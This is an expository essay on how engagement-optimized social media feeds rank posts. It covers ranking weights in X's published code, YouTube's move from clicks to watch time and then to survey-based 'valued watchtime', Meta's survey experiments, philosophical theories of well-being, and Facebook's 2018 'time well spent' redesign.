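# Engagement-optimized recommender feeds as a record of personalized optimization

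## How a personalized feed chooses what each person sees

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. On Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), recommender systems fill the feed, the scrolling column of posts or videos that a person sees on opening the app. Facebook alone personalizes its Feed for more than two billion people. Yet nearly all these feeds choose items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning any recorded action by a user on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or a few seconds of watching. That makes them the largest existing test of whether an optimizer that fits its choices to each person still goes wrong by pursuing one measure for everybody. Personalization could remedy the failures of what the political scientist James Scott called high modernism, confident planning that remade people's lives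 to fit a single scheme, but whether it does depends partly on how much of the system differs from one person to the next.

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arvind Narayanan describes how feeds changed over two decades. At first, people saw posts from the accounts they followed. Once platforms added a button for resharing, people also saw whatever those accounts reshared. Today they increasingly see whatever software predicts they will engage with, regardless of who posted it, and TikTok comes closest to showing only such posts. The older arrangement survives as the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, usually from followed accounts. Platforms moved away from it because there were too many posts for people to see. By 2016, according to Instagram, its users were missing 70 percent of the posts in their feeds, so some rule had to determine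 which 30 percent they saw.

Early ranking rules were partly the same for everyone. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, combined a hand-written estimate of how much a user cared about the poster with a weight for the type of post, and it favoured newer posts. Engineers set the type weights by judging what people in general found engaging, ranking photos above text, for instance. Machine learning made that judgement unnecessary and feeds more individual in this respect, since a trained model can learn that one person responds to photos and another to events.

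### Candidates and predictions

Scoring every post on a platform for every visitor would take far too long, so the system first narrows the posts to a smaller set of candidates. In Narayanan's account, this step is quick but not very accurate, and it leaves a few hundred posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an August 2026 blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of X's published code, describes a few thousand candidates for each request on X, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown.

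A guide to feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes three kinds of candidate posts: those from accounts the user follows, those that these accounts have interacted with, and those with no connection to the user. Platforms use the last group to discover new interests. Critics worry most about this group because it contains things the user never asked to see.

The system then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post, based on how similar users treated similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they have engaged with the same things, and posts count as similar mainly if the same people have engaged with them. Age, language and location help when someone has just joined, and a post's topic helps when nobody has seen it yet, but the record of behaviour soon matters more than both. Narayanan calculates that a person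 who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of what appears, creates a record of more than half a million interactions.

The mathematics goes back to a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, when it released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for the best improvement to its recommendations. The leading entries all came to use a method called matrix factorization. It starts with a table that has a row for each viewer, a column for each video, and a mark wherever a viewer has reacted to a video. Most cells are empty. If videos varied in how funny and informative they were, and viewers varied in how much they cared about each quality, a few numbers per viewer and per video would be enough to reproduce the marks and fill in the empty cells. The method finds such numbers from the marks alone, without any label identifying one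 of the qualities as humour. The original method is too slow for billions of posts, and many platforms now use models that represent users and posts as points in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where a short distance between a user and a post means a likely match.

Recommendations draw on very little theory about human beings. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan finds that their knowledge shapes the design of the apps and has little effect on the recommendations, which are based on patterns in behaviour.

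### The ranking score

The predictions still have to become an order. Most feeds multiply each predicted probability by a weight and add up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

Suppose the system is comparing two posts for one reader, with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 5 for a share.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score | P("worth my time") | Score with survey term |
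|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.85 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35. Post B scores 0.06 + 0.80 + 0.15 = 1.01 and ranks first, mostly because the reader is four times as likely to comment on it. B may be a quarrel, but the formula has no term for that. If the company surveys a sample of users about whether posts were worth their time, trains a model to predict their answers, and adds that prediction to the score with a weight of 5, A gains 1.50 and B gains 0.50. A then ranks first, even though the reader's habits haven't changed. A ranks above B only when the survey weight is more than 3.3.

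A second reader likes the two posts at the same rates as the first but never comments or shares. This reader sees A first even without the survey, because A scores 0.10 and the other post scores 0.06. People at the company chose the weights, which are the same for both readers, so the two feeds differ because the readers' probabilities differ.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the real weights from the code that X released in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that the viewer will take that action, not by a count of past actions. X's engineers added a note to the code to correct some readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average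 more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score. If, for illustration, the probabilities were 0.02 for a like and 0.00001 for a report, the like would add 0.01 to the score and the report would subtract about 0.002.

The weights also change over time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of each new release, put a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72 by December 2026. The changes since 2023 are larger. When Twitter first published its ranking code that year, a reply weighed as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. By August 2026, a reply weighed as much as five.

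After computing the sum, platforms adjust the ranking. To keep one author from filling the feed of a reader who engages with all their posts, X multiplies the score of the author's second post by 0.625, the third by about 0.44, and so on down to a floor of 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow by 0.75, then rearranges the top posts to separate near-duplicates. Facebook likewise spreads out posts from the same Page or Group, and it lowers posts that its models classify as problematic. It then adds recommended posts from outside the user's connections, and finally advertisements.

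Platforms collect several kinds of evidence, including likes and survey answers. The fullest public account is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Besides engagement, it describes quality metrics, which give an item the same score for every user, such as a score for spam or informativeness. In an item-level survey, users answer questions about one item. In a user-level survey, they answer questions about their whole experience of the platform, or about their attitudes or life in general. User controls are settings such as "block", "mute" and "see less". On most platforms, at most a few percent of users touch them. Retention is whether and how often people come back, which companies usually measure as daily or monthly active users.

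### How good the predictions are

Users don't engage with most of the posts a personalized feed recommends. Narayanan put the chance of engagement as of 2023 at below 1 percent on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. A model's estimates can still be accurate at these rates. If it gives each post a 1 percent chance of a like and users like one in a hundred, its estimates are correct, and the low rate reflects how hard people are to predict. Users tolerate the low hit rate because they can skip a post with a flick of the thumb.

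Small improvements still add up across a population. If a new model raises the chance of a like from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, someone who sees 100 posts a day will like one extra post every ten days and never notice. Across 100 million such users, that is ten million extra likes a day, and people who make posts for a living will notice and adapt. Narayanan argues that these systems are powerful at this level, because they find the posts that will spread widely and match obscure ones to the few people who care about them. Harm adds up in the same way, so it may be large in total even when it is too small to detect in one user's week.

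Predictions of survey answers are weak too. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for around 4 percent of the variation. In the invented example, the term that raised post A's score would in practice be a rough guess about any particular reader.

Large language models have begun to change the prediction stage. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that the ranker X released in January 2026 uses an architecture ported from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists a statement by Musk that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm. So far, the goal has not changed. X says that the Grok-based model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and that the final score is still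 a weighted combination of those predictions.

A model that can read a post could in principle also judge the post itself, and there are signs of this on X. Mick describes a Grok-based check that labels posts that fish for replies. According to comments in the code, predicted replies to a labelled post no longer count towards its rank, though Mick could not confirm that this setting was on. X's releases generally have this problem, because outsiders cannot check that the company's servers run the published code with the published settings. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the January release was of little use for understanding the platform, though that was before X added the weights in August.

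### Four things a company can "maximize"

Critics often say that platforms maximize engagement, and platforms often deny it. Both can be right, because "maximize engagement" can refer to decisions at four different levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish them as follows.

| Level | What it compares | Time span | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Totals for the company or a team | No fixed span | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to posts that break the rules |
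| Holdout goal | Users with a team's new features and a random group without them | 6 to 12 months | Change in active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Users with and without one new feature | 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking score | Candidate posts for one person | Each time the feed loads | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps on an older or simpler version for comparison. A long holdout can reverse the result of a short test. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed whose ranking score left out some quality terms, chiefly those that pushed down clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with views up by about 0.4 percent, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The results of a two-week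 launch test would presumably have supported removing the quality terms permanently.

Nobody can reliably measure how much seeing one post changes the chance that a person still uses the app next year, so companies cannot score posts directly on retention. They use engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of the thing it wants, because engagement data is available for every post within seconds. The remaining problem is to weight different kinds of engagement so that optimizing the score improves retention. Experiments can test only a few combinations of weights, because each needs many users and a long time. Studies of existing data can cover more, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that analysts cannot fully adjust for. Workshop participants broadly agreed that actions involving effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark,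 deserve more weight than similar actions that involve less. YouTube followed similar reasoning in 2012 when it switched from clicks to watch time.

### In what sense the measure is single

The measure combines many signals. Facebook's Feed uses more than 100 prediction models, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in X's ranker. The weights also vary somewhat from person to person. Meta points out that likes are a good guide to one person's interests but a poor guide for someone who never uses the button, for whom time spent reading is more informative, and it says each prediction's influence varies accordingly. The worked example simplifies this by using one fixed set of weights for both readers.

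The same test determines which signals enter every user's score and how much weight they get. Generally, a signal gains weight if it helps bring people back and sell advertising. The clearest evidence is how the platforms differ. The Knight guide observes that YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the number of people who see an advertisement, whereas Facebook and X more commonly charge for actions such as clicks or purchases. YouTube and TikTok optimize heavily for watching, while Facebook and X optimize heavily for interaction. This difference is hard to explain by what each platform's users consider a good life.

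Companies also have reasons to give weight to quality. Cunningham and colleagues mention advertisers' tastes, regulators, app stores, the press and ordinary ethical concern, and they report that most platforms do give quality weight, even though this reduces short-term engagement somewhat. Concern about retention can limit how far companies act on these motives. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model on users' survey answers to demote posts that were "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company launched a weaker one. "Single" is therefore a fair description of the final test, with exceptions at the margin, but not of the data.

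### What engagement can tell about a person's good

Platform engineers defend this arrangement on the principle that designers should not impose their views about content, because they can see in the data whether users want more of something. Narayanan describes this principle as widespread among engineers. It treats engagement as revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, as opposed to stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked.

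What people engage with differs from what they say they like in a predictable direction. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarizes a Stanford-led study that found X's feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. Part of the reason is that platforms prefer to record feedback that users give without trying, because there is so much more of it. Over the years they have moved from ratings to likes to how long a user pauses. Narayanan argues that this favours quick, automatic reactions over considered ones. A person may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and linger on an angry video that they later regret watching.

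Stated preferences are not necessarily more accurate than revealed preferences. People give answers that make them look good, and small changes in wording can change survey results. Someone who calls a silly video a waste of time may have needed the break. Judging which kind of evidence is better requires some idea of what it is meant to show.

The obvious candidate is well-being, or how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers' theories of well-being fall mostly into three families. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Engagement could at best track how much a person enjoys their time on the app. It doesn't measure how they feel an hour later or what else they might have done that evening, and anger can make people stop scrolling as well as delight can.

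Desire theories hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. Of the theories of well-being, they give the most support to engagement as a measure, since actions are evidence of wants. But a feed can register only wants that some available post might satisfy, and only at their strength in that moment. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would keep after informed reflection. People can also want to scroll less, and no action on a post expresses that desire. Quitting the app does express it, and would lower retention. But Narayanan notes that someone may take six months to conclude that an app has done nothing for them, and by then the company has made countless changes and cannot tell which of them was responsible.

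On the third view, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Engagement matches these goods only by chance. A comment to an old friend may be part of a friendship, but it counts the same in the score as a comment in a fight with a stranger. Quality metrics could come closer, since a score for informativeness doesn't depend on who is reading the post. But someone at the company would then have to decide for everyone which things are good, the kind of judgement that personalization had seemed to make unnecessary.

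## YouTube and Meta: from clicks to watch time to user surveys

YouTube has changed its main proxy twice since 2011, moving from clicks to watch time and then adding predictions of how viewers would rate a video in a survey. Meta has also added survey predictions for its short videos. Both companies had found that people could do more of what the system counted without getting more out of the videos.

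### From clicks to watch time

The engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. He recalled on the YouTube blog in 2021 that the 2008 recommender had ranked videos by popularity on one "Trending" page, which few people watched. By 2011 his team was using machine learning to maximize clicks. Views soared, but Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) describes how many of them came from people who hadn't found what they wanted. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch landing and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer would give up and try another video, and the system counted every one of these clicks as a success.

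On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to rank by watch time. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, so YouTube warned uploaders that shortening a video just to get more people to finish it wouldn't help. Daily views immediately fell by about 20 percent. The number of visitors held steady, and total watch time grew by about 50 percent a year over the next three years. One man who made misleading videos for a living told Goodrow that he could no longer pay his mortgage. Later in 2012 YouTube moved its search results to watch time too.

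Cunningham and colleagues cite this switch as a case in which clicks fell at first and retention later rose. Their source is a 2021 post in which Goodrow mentions the fall in views but not a rise in retention. The public evidence that people watched longer is therefore better than the evidence that they came back more often.

In an interview with WNYC Studios about the "Reply Girls", uploaders who had gamed the suggestions, Goodrow explained the change from clicks to watch time by comparing it to buying a camera. Clicks are like a shop assistant telling you which camera sells best, and watch time is like hearing from customers how much they liked it. The comparison overstates what watch time measured, because YouTube had not yet asked viewers how much they liked the videos. YouTube was inferring that people who watched more were happier, and its 2012 announcement mentioned in the same paragraph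 that more watching would bring in more revenue.

Late in 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. They reached it in October 2016, according to Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog post that draws on a book by the investor John Doerr. A lawyer for the plaintiff questioned Goodrow about this goal in February 2026, during a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. He replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). His reply doesn't contradict the documents outright, because a company can have a goal for viewing time without using it as its ranking formula. But the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube used such goals to decide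 how to pay staff and how to build its recommender.

Watch time had weaknesses too. In 2015 Goodrow's team noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos spreading on people's homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Doerr's book, report that watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but after three months was higher than in a holdout group. In his 2021 post, Goodrow mentions only a rise of 0.5 percent over two and a half months. It is unclear whether 0.5 percent was the early loss, the later gain or both. Since watch time eventually rose in both accounts, they don't show what YouTube would have done if the loss had been permanent.

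### How a survey answer enters the ranking score

By 2019 YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time", partly to answer criticism that the site was addictive, but hadn't decided how it would work. Goodrow's 2021 post describes a similar measure, "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five.

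Few viewers are surveyed about any particular video, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has and ranks videos partly by how the model predicts everyone else would answer. These predictions work like the survey term that lifted post A in the worked example. YouTube holds back some answers from training to test the model. Such predictions are rough, with a typical correlation of only about 0.2 on one platform. But a small random sample has an advantage over engagement data, because a small group of very active users often produces most of the likes and comments.

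However, survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those who see it respond, which gives at most one answer for every 10,000 views. A model trained on all the data together will learn little from these answers because records of clicks and watch time far outnumber them. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate part of the model on the answers alone, then used it to push the main model towards ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

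Li and colleagues tested the system for a week in two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 percent in one and 0.5 percent in the other, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. They take the extra viewing as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show that. Watch time is also an odd way to confirm the value of a survey meant to correct watch time. The survey question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once can't answer it.

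Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video feed, uses a similar method. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking users how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2 percent. The feed now gives a modest boost to videos the model predicts users will rate highly and demotes those it predicts they will rate poorly. In a test on more than ten million people, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.8 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

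Much of this model's input comes from engagement predictions the main ranking system already makes. The survey therefore adds less new information about each viewer than one might expect. The system mostly uses it to learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a good rating.

Survey results also depend on how the company words its questions and answer choices. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely give anything below a four on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube once offered choices running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Asking users whether a post makes them angry can produce quite different results from asking whether it would make people angry. A company therefore needs some way to decide which questions produce answers worth using.

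### Meta's comparison of three questions

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of such a choice. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers, all at Meta, surveyed users of the video feed on a large social media platform in 18 countries. They asked three questions: "Was this video worth your time?", "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and a third, which they named Retentive Relevance, about how likely people were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just been shown. Each question had five possible answers and went to a separate sample. The questions appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped.

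Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict who would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal amount. Their starting model used 28 days of each person's behaviour, their activity that day, their reactions to the video and some demographic facts. The researchers then added the answers to one survey question at a time.

| Survey answer added | Number of answers | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little recorded activity |
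|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among people with little recorded activity, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. The three questions overlap. Bakhshi and colleagues report that the return question has a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with the question about interests. But both figures lie outside the confidence intervals printed beside them, so there is an error somewhere and neither correlation is reliable.

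Unsurprisingly, people's answers to a question about coming back predict whether they come back. Someone who is about to give up on an app may answer "unlikely" about any video, however good. The answer may therefore reflect the person's attachment to the app as much as the video, and the forecasts can't separate the two.

A live experiment comes closer to separating them. Bakhshi and colleagues built a model that predicts how any user would answer the return question about any video. The ranking system gave a fixed boost to videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 and left those between 0.38 and 0.76 alone. It demoted videos below 0.38, more strongly the lower they scored. After 14 days, sessions per user were up by 0.030 percent, with a margin of error of 0.026. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one extra time a year. Complaints changed much more, with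 reported content falling by 1.36 percent and "not interested" feedback by 2.6 percent. People were evidently seeing fewer videos they objected to, which is a real benefit even if they hardly came back more often.

The experiment did not measure well-being, or satisfaction over any longer period. The 2025 version of the paper stated that engagement signals fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the version published in conference proceedings in May 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference to satisfaction in the abstract with "future return to the platform".

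### User judgments as forecasts of return

A company that prefers whichever question best predicts return visits is treating the user's judgment as a forecast of retention. Users who answer "Was this video worth your time?" are making a judgment about their own lives, but on the test that Bakhshi and colleagues applied, their answers did not help predict return visits. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop likewise reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention while others did not, depending on the wording and on how the company defined retention.

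YouTube's current statements fit this reading fairly well. According to its help pages, the recommender is meant to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In a 2025 interview reported by Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, said that satisfaction meant trying to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 interview in which he described the aim as long-term value to the user, measured by whether people return and feel that YouTube delivered. He added, "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable", since a viewer may sit waiting for a payoff that never comes. He also said that the weight of each signal varies between people, between devices and from moment to moment.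 YouTube gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much viewers' feelings count when they conflict with whether viewers return. The Mozilla Foundation, which has studied complaints about YouTube's recommendations, disputes the company's account and argues that it still puts engagement ahead of well-being.

Two facts complicate the inference. On Reels, Meta uses the question about interests and reports better retention as a result, although the answers had added almost nothing to forecasts of who would return. Evidently, a question can improve a feed without predicting which users will return. But Meta also cites the retention gain as part of the evidence that the survey works.

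The other complication is that companies use surveys to support judgments about quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12 percent. YouTube can also overrule users when satisfaction and quality conflict. Goodrow wrote that some people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but this is no reason to recommend them.

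A user's opinion can influence the feed if it predicts visits or agrees with a standard the company already holds. Cases where it prevailed against both are hard to find. The decisive case would be a survey term that users endorsed but that made them visit less. Facebook's model of posts that were "bad for the world" came close, but the company launched a weaker version after visits fell.

Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organizers, replies on the companies' behalf in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024). He argues that people who come back to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. This argument supports retention better than watch time, because staying in a feed takes no decision, whereas coming back means choosing it over other activities. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) offers some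 theoretical support. It uses a mathematical model to show that optimizing engagement can leave users much worse off. But a platform that takes users' benefit into account, and cares about the future almost as much as the present, can achieve nearly the best possible results for both engagement and user benefit. It does so by showing items that might turn out to be very rewarding alongside safe, popular ones.

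Habit is the weak point in Stray's argument. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models each user as two decision-makers, one considered and one impulsive. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q; otherwise it is done and gains nothing more from the session. At each step, the impulsive self may take over and keep scrolling, with probability p. If q is 0.9, p is 0.8, and every item is worthwhile until the considered self is done, the person sees an average of 1/(1 − q) = 10 items that they want, followed by p/(1 − p) = 4 that they don't. If the platform finds more tempting items and p rises to 0.9, the unwanted items increase from four to nine, and the session grows from 14 items to 19 with no added benefit to the person.

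That calculation concerns a single session, but habit can also bring people back. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports severe patterns of addiction in large-scale data on short-video use. Its main purpose is to reduce them, and more varied recommendations helped in simulations. The paper also suggests that a platform could, for commercial purposes, schedule content to keep adult users returning over the long term without burning them out. Retention would be high under such a policy whether or not people were glad to be back. Return visits are therefore reasonable evidence that people value a feed if they could easily stop using it, but poor evidence if they are trying to stop and can't.

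People's judgments can also help predict outcomes other than return. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. These guesses correlated 0.69 with the ratings the same people later gave, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models that the researchers trained. Adding the guess to all the information available to the models cut the prediction error by 26 percent. But the trained models did about as well as people at ranking an individual member's films, and at least as well on old, heavily rated films.

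Only 551 of the 26,020 guesses were followed by a usable rating, so the result covers only films that people went on to rate. Members also ignored 98.8 percent of the prompts, and people wouldn't answer such a question before every 20-second video. Even so, the study gives a reason other than retention for asking people: they know things about their own taste that their recorded behaviour leaves out.

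### Quality signals and user controls

Participants in the 2024 workshop reached firmer conclusions about quality than about surveys. Many had found that engagement and quality conflict, most strongly for posts about politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher, and two other platforms said they also used modified ranking in these areas. Participants generally believed that many quality signals raise retention in the long run. Several platforms had tried one such signal, the variety of people who engage with a post, since posts that appeal across political lines tend to be better by other measures.

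Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence at the time that this helped retention. Meta and Kuaishou have since reported some, but all of it comes from their own tests, and the two tests with a stated length lasted 7 and 14 days. Facebook's test of removing quality terms took two years to show its full effect.

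Changes to ranking typically shift broader outcomes, such as well-being or political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is 5 percent of the usual spread between people. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it very difficult to raise general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on these outcomes, because a small average change can include large changes for a few people, and an experiment on individual users doesn't measure how publishers adapt to a new ranking.

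A recommender can also undo an intervention by learning from people's reactions to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a temporary campaign to promote digital well-being. The campaign changed what people saw, and their reactions gave the recommender new data. The evidence suggests that the recommender's updates then reversed the campaign's intended effect. Temporarily adding a worthwhile signal may not achieve much if the rest of the system keeps learning from engagement.

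YouTube has relied on quality signals most heavily in response to the charge that its recommendations led people to extreme channels. Much of the public evidence for that charge is personal stories. Corby-Tuech collects several from the press, including one about a Brazilian teenager whom YouTube directed from guitar videos to a guitar teacher's far-right rants. These stories show that YouTube sometimes recommended extreme videos, but not how often, or whether the viewers would have found them anyway. Goodrow replied in 2021 that recent independent studies had found no steering towards extremes, and that what people watched reflected preferences also visible in their other online habits. His own figures suggest that recommendations had still played some part. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels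 they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 percent. Users' choices may well explain most extreme viewing since then, but not necessarily before.

Controls such as "not interested" let users correct the feed themselves, which helps when they don't want more of what they watched or liked. Some YouTube users told the Mozilla Foundation that they watched "guilty pleasures" they didn't want recommended again, and Meta has found that some people like a post and then ask to see less of the same. But Stray puts the share of people who use controls at 1 or 2 percent. Defaults can greatly increase how many people use a setting. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35 percent left them hidden.

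Controls that take a single tap work better. Facebook placed a small X in the corner of each post and trained a model to predict which posts each user would dislike. Using those predictions in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 percent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. In March 2026, YouTube published a guide to its own controls, which include turning off watch history and blocking recommendations from particular channels (PPC Land, *YouTube's hidden controls*, 2026). Three months later, it replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short-video feed, with a heart.

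## Facebook's 2018 "time well spent" redesign

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the goal he gave product managers for the feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He said this would be better for users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site as a result. The redesign went further than survey terms like YouTube's, which correct a ranking item by item, because it replaced the measure by which Facebook judged the whole feed. Much of what outsiders know about the new measure comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to Congress and regulators in 2021.

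### What the slogan meant

Zuckerberg called the goal "time well spent", a phrase his critics already used. Joe Edelman says he coined it in 2013 in a conversation with Tristan Harris, then at Google, whose slides about respecting users' attention had gone viral inside the company. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* dates the movement to those slides. In 2016 Harris left Google to run a nonprofit called Time Well Spent, which he hoped would do for screen time what the "organic" label did for food (Griffith, 2016).

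Newton (2018) writes in *‘Time well spent’ is shaping up to be tech’s next big debate* that Harris wanted companies to stop measuring comments and shares and to judge themselves by what they contributed to people's lives. Zuckerberg considered time on Facebook well spent if independent research showed that people valued it and felt better about themselves afterwards. The two aims overlap, but Facebook's new measure ended up rewarding comments and shares most.

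Edelman asked for more than either of them. His open letter, *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)* (2018), defined values as a person's ideas about how they want to live, especially about which relationships and actions have lasting importance. Software can make it harder to live by these ideas than social conventions do, because people can defy a convention but often can't use an app in a way its designers didn't intend. Someone who values honesty, for example, may find that honest posts get fewer likes. Edelman wanted Facebook to find out what its users valued and to redesign its products around the "huge diversity of values" among them, and he asked whether a company could do so without imposing its own values. On this view, Facebook would have to personalize the goal of the feed as well as the posts in it. In a profile on the discussion site Alignment Forum, Edelman says that his survey-based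 metrics led directly to changes in Facebook's ranking. But the measure Facebook adopted in 2018 scored everyone's interactions on the same point scale.

### Passive and active use

Facebook had published its scientific case a month before the redesign. In *Hard Questions*, a December 2017 post on the company's site, Ginsberg and Burke argued that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. Reading and watching without responding (passive use) tends to leave people feeling worse, while exchanging messages and comments (active use) tends to help.

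Ginsberg and Burke, both of Facebook, cited several studies. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. A survey by researchers at Yale and UC San Diego found worse mental health among people who clicked about four times as many links as the average user or gave twice as many likes. In Facebook's own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon, people who exchanged more messages, comments and Timeline posts said they came to feel better supported, less depressed and less lonely, especially when they talked with close friends. At Cornell, stressed students who scrolled through their own Facebook profiles for five minutes gained more self-affirmation than students who looked at a stranger's profile.

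These results don't divide neatly into passive and active use. Liking a post is an action, yet people who liked a lot of posts reported worse mental health. The Cornell students benefited without contacting anyone. In the study with Kraut, people benefited from interacting one to one, but not from just broadcasting status updates. The evidence better supported the narrower claim that people benefit from exchanges with those they are close to.

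Facebook's well-being team had also surveyed users about their emotional reactions to the site. *These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed* (Abril, 2019) reported that people in this research felt better the more they commented on and liked posts, and that the findings helped drive the redesign. Jennifer Grygiel of Syracuse University objected that no research inside Facebook could be truly independent while Zuckerberg was the majority shareholder.

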